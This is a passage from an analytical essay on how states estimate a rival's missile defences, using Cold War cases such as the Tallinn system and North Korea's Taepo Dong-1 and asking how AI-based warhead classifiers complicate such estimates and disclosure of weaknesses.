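An observer can also ask what purpose would explain the owner's purchases and bases. American agencies argued over one such question for seven years. In July 1964 a satellite photographed new launch sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. The sites had no missiles or radars yet, and analysts could see nothing nearby that needed special protection. That suggested a barrier across the route that American bombers and missiles would take, but it could have been meant to stop either the bombers or the missiles.

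The answer mattered because the Soviets later built more than 100 of these sites, with 18 to 30 launchers each. Even if each launcher had only a modest ability to stop missiles, roughly 2,000 or more of them would have been far more important than the 64 around Moscow.

The most useful evidence concerned components that a missile defence could not work without. CIA analysts thought it would need large, electronically steered radars, but many of the sites were outside the range of those radars. The analysts also expected to see storage for nuclear warheads, since interceptors were not accurate enough to destroy a missile's warhead without them, but they found no such storage.

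In February 1966, analysts thought a photograph showed a missile with three boosters and no wings, which would suit a very fast interceptor for use against missiles. By August 1967 they had realized that it showed a winged missile from another angle, with a confusing shadow. Wings work only in air, so the missile was probably meant to shoot down aircraft.

The Army and the Air Force were not convinced, arguing in 1968 that the Soviets would hardly spend so much on defence against bombers when missiles had become the greater danger. Manteuffel thinks they overlooked how long weapons take to build. The programme had begun about ten years earlier, when the United States was planning a high-flying supersonic bomber that it later cancelled. Purchases show what armed forces wanted when they placed the order, and they may keep buying a weapon after the reason for it disappears.

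An internal CIA memo pointed out that the agencies' opinions closely matched their interests. The Air Force, which took the most alarming view, would get new missiles if the threat was real. The Army would run any American missile defence. The Navy, whose submarines operated in areas the Soviet system did not face, thought the system had "negligible capabilities against ballistic missiles". The Air Force also had a more respectable reason for caution, since it had to make sure its missiles reached their targets.

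CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* says that by 1964 the agencies had more data on Soviet missiles, and therefore more opportunities to disagree about what it meant. Proving that a weapon lacks some ability is especially hard. A memo from the NRO, which runs American spy satellites, warned that a missile defence disguised as an air defence would be hard to identify, partly because air defence missiles often transmit no telemetry in tests. The 1968 estimate called a missile defence role unlikely but could not rule it out.

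Observers can also watch how crews train. If operators regularly practise taking over from their software, their commanders presumably expect it to fail sometimes. But a rival can stage exercises for foreign satellites, and even genuine exercises show only what the rival believes about its system. In 1991, the coalition against Iraq trained with Patriot in good faith and still expected far too much of it.

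### Captured equipment, replicas and spies

By the time of the CIA's *Field test Number 47*, most of American intelligence agreed that the Tallinn missile had only a marginal ability to stop ballistic missiles. Exported missiles removed the remaining doubt by showing that it could not intercept them at all. Libya fired several at American aircraft in 1986 and missed every time, and NATO acquired some from East Germany when Germany reunified in 1990, 26 years after the first photograph.

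Captured equipment would be even more valuable if it ran AI. An interceptor might carry a copy of the model that picks out warheads, and a rival that obtained the interceptor could test thousands of decoys on the real software. The owner could encrypt the model to prevent this, or retrain it after learning of the loss. States also seldom export their defences against long-range missiles, so a rival could wait a long time to obtain such an interceptor.

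If a state cannot get the real equipment, it can build a replica and attack that. In *The Yo-Yo Story*, Ahern describes how American analysts reconstructed an unfamiliar Soviet missile-guidance radar through concerted observation, imaginative analysis and a lucky break. A replica works best when the result depends on physics. For example, if a balloon and a warhead reflect a given radar's signal in exactly the same way, neither the replica nor the original can distinguish them.

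Copying a rival's AI involves much more guesswork. Suppose a state trains ten classifiers in different ways and its new decoy fools all ten. By the arithmetic used for missile tests, it can be 95 per cent confident that the decoy would fool at least 74 per cent of classifiers of that kind. But the rival's classifier may be of a different kind. Separately built models often make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools the state's replicas is more likely to fool the rival's classifier too. These shared mistakes also make a backup model less useful to the rival.

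A spy could steal the model or the test reports, and might be the only source who could describe a fault directly. But a spy cannot report a fault that the owner hasn't found, and may pass on boasts or planted stories. According to a CIA document, a Soviet attaché in Ottawa told his American counterpart in the early 1960s that Soviet missile defences could already distinguish warheads from decoys. At the time, the first launchers around Moscow were still years from being ready.

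### North Korea's third stage and the direction of the errors

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would be able to hit the contiguous United States with a ballistic missile for 15 years. In 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld warned that such threats were growing faster than the agencies had reported. Six weeks later, in August, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepo Dong-1, when American analysts had expected two stages. In *Reinforce the Gates*, Spadiliero (2026) sees the launch as proof that the United States had heavily underestimated North Korea.

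Walpole (1998), the official responsible for these estimates, gave a more mixed account in *North Korea's Taepo Dong Launch and Some Implications*. He conceded that nobody, including outside experts who had seen the secret evidence, had predicted the third stage. But North Korea had tested the separation of several stages roughly when the agencies expected. Some analysts had also been too pessimistic, forecasting that a larger missile, the Taepo Dong-2, would have flown by then.

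The third stage failed, and North Korea did not fly a weapon able to reach the American mainland until 2017. The 15-year forecast was therefore right about the date. But the analysts, who had followed the missile for years, did not foresee that its makers might try to get there by adding that stage. A rival could make the same kind of mistake about a missile defence if the owner used new software to connect radars and interceptors that everyone had already counted.

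| Estimate | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1965: the Soviets could defend 20–30 areas by 1975 | They defended Moscow | Too high |
| 1967: the Tallinn missile can stop ballistic missiles (US Air Force) | It could not | Too high |
| 1967: the Tallinn missile is for use against aircraft (CIA) | It was | None |
| Before August 1998: the Taepo Dong-1 has two stages | It flew with three | Too low |
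| March 1998: the Taepo Dong-2 could fly this year | It did not | Too high |

The errors about defences were mostly overestimates, and incentives help explain why. A planner who underestimates a rival's defence may leave the country unable to retaliate, while one who overestimates it wastes money. Overestimating therefore looks prudent, and it also suits anyone who wants to buy new weapons. But a few famous American cases can't show how often intelligence agencies are wrong, and the CIA and the Navy judged the Tallinn missile correctly.

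The government acted on the more alarming possibility anyway. In November 1964, four months after the first photograph of Tallinn and before the agencies had taken sides, it decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Buying the new land-based missiles alone cost about $12 billion, when the whole defence budget for 1965 was $51 billion. A better intelligence report in 1967 would have come too late to save much of that money.

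### What AI hides from a camera

Analysts made progress on the Tallinn missile when they saw that it had wings. A neural network has no comparable visible feature. Its abilities depend on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learned from that data, and both can be stored on a disk in a locked room. Two radar stations could look identical from space even if one ran a model that was years old and the other ran one retrained that morning.

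The number of advanced chips a rival owns may be a poor guide to how well its military AI can pick out warheads. Outsiders can estimate that number, and it gives a rough idea of how large a model the country could train. But the model may have to be small enough to run on an interceptor, and its makers are more likely to be short of recordings of missile tests than of chips. A country with modest data centres and a hundred well-recorded tests could have a better model than one with enormous data centres and ten tests.

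Public benchmarks are not much better evidence. A country's chatbots may top every ranking in mathematics and programming even if its armed forces lack a good warhead classifier. Even a score on the right sort of task can mislead. A rival that saw only the results of Shaya's radar network on familiar scenes would have thought it excellent.

The number and kind of a rival's flight tests may be a better clue. A model can learn from real recordings only if somebody flew the missiles, and foreign observers can count many of those flights. If a rival has flown few tests with realistic decoys, most of its training data must come from simulations or from watching other countries' launches. An observing country also knows which of its own decoys the rival has never had a chance to record in flight.

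A state could also provoke the system and watch how it reacts. Manteuffel notes that Soviet crews used all their radars to track U-2 spy planes, which made it easy for the Americans to learn about new radars. A modern state might release strange objects from a research rocket and see which ones a rival's radar followed. But this would give the rival recordings to train its system on, and the rival could deliberately follow the wrong objects.

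AI can also help observers by searching photographs and radio signals for patterns that people miss, but it can't recover information that never leaves the rival's building. Because software can improve without any visible sign, a cautious government may plan as if every interceptor it can count will work. AI could therefore lead governments to overestimate a rival's defenses even more than they did in the Cold War.

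### A gap between two uncertain numbers

To estimate the reliability gap, a government has to subtract one uncertain number from another. Suppose state A estimates from tests that its own defence works 60 to 85 per cent of the time, and from spies and satellites that B's works 35 to 75 per cent of the time. State B has tested its own system and has to guess at A's.

| | A's reliability | B's reliability | Gap between the midpoints |
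|---|---|---|---|
| As A sees it | 60–85% | 35–75% | A ahead by 17.5 points |
| As B sees it | 30–80% | 55–80% | B ahead by 12.5 points |

Both governments think they are ahead, though neither has made a mistake. If both systems work 70 per cent of the time, all four ranges are correct and neither government is ahead.

A's reliability ranges for the two systems overlap between 60 and 75 per cent, so A can't be sure that it has the better system. At the extremes, B could be ahead by 15 points or A by 50. If both ranges are 95 per cent intervals with independent, bell-shaped errors, A's lead is between about −6 and +41 points, and there is roughly a 7 per cent chance that B's system is better. More tests of its own system would not help A much. Even if A knew its own reliability was exactly 72.5 per cent, its lead could still be anywhere from −2.5 to +37.5 points.

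In practice, A would probably be less certain than this. The ranges apply to conditions like those of the tests, and a shared failure in wartime could put either system far outside its range. These methods are not precise enough for a government to know that it is ten points ahead.

### Overrated, then underrated

Governments may also overrate a countermeasure at first and underrate it later, a pattern in attitudes to technology that Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. People who overrate a machine may trust it over their own judgement. Horowitz's examples include Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 because they trusted the system's mistaken identification.

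In the second period, the technology has improved but people's trust in it has not caught up. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred their soldiers to use familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. In the third period, people's expectations become more accurate as they gain experience with the technology. Not every invention goes through all these periods. Opinions of DVD players, for instance, seem to have risen steadily as the players improved.

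Horowitz mainly discusses how armed forces judge their own AI, but the pattern could also apply to how they judge a rival's. Experience corrects the mistakes, but a nuclear countermeasure might never be used. Its owner could overrate it for decades because the tests keep succeeding. One failure on a test range could then make everyone underrate it, even after engineers had fixed the fault. The owner and its rival could also be at different points in this pattern at the same time, since they see different evidence.

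Horowitz mainly argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. A state that feels secure can keep people in charge of warning and launch, while one that fears losing its weapons might accept an unreliable automatic system because it reacts faster. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States, whose officials have shown little enthusiasm for it.

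It seems plausible that a state would automate its forces if it feared for its nuclear arsenal, but the evidence is thin, and Horowitz expects the question to be settled in the coming years. The main example is Russia, with its nuclear torpedo Poseidon. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and Horowitz links its interest in uncrewed weapons to weakness in its conventional forces. If the claim is right, though, a countermeasure can make a rival automate its forces just by appearing to work. The countermeasure's owner would then face a more accident-prone opponent while relying on a defence that might fail.

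### Whether to show or hide a weakness

An owner that knows its system is weak can admit it or bluff. The Soviet Union often bluffed. It claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages from a machine", yet in 1961 it had four launch pads for intercontinental missiles, while the United States had almost 200. The CIA document records that in 1964 the Soviet news agency praised an interceptor's "exceptional reliability" and a Soviet scientist claimed a hit rate of about 70 per cent in tests.

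Bluffing may have protected the Soviet Union while it was weak, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more. When spy planes and satellites revealed how few missiles the Soviets had, the United States scaled back its plans but still added more than 1,000 missiles. That suggests a rival will sometimes build less once it learns that its opponent is weak.

Revealing a defence's weakness could greatly reduce the number of warheads that land on its owner in a war. The rival in the earlier example built 250 warheads to land 50, because it expected the defence to stop 80 per cent. If it learned that the defence stops only 40 per cent, it would need just 84. If the owner hid the weakness, 150 warheads would land in a war instead of about 50. Against a small state that couldn't afford the extra warheads, hiding the weakness might be better, because doubt about the defence could discourage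 an attack.

Admitting a weakness also works only if the rival believes it. The Soviets could have tried to prove that the Tallinn missile was useless against ballistic missiles, but they would have had to show how its radar and guidance worked, which would have helped American bombers get past it. A software flaw is even harder to disclose, because demonstrating it would show the rival how to exploit it, and the rival can't check that the owner won't repair it the following week.

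Limits on hardware are much easier to show. An owner can publish how many interceptors it has and how large an attack they are meant to stop, and a rival can check the number of interceptors by satellite. This shows the most the system could do without revealing how to defeat it. For most owners facing a large nuclear rival, it is probably best to disclose this limit but share specific faults only with the officials and leaders who must decide how far to rely on the system. If the United States did this with Golden Dome, Russia and China might still assume that every interceptor would work, but they would have less reason to prepare for thousands of interceptors that the United States did not intend to build.
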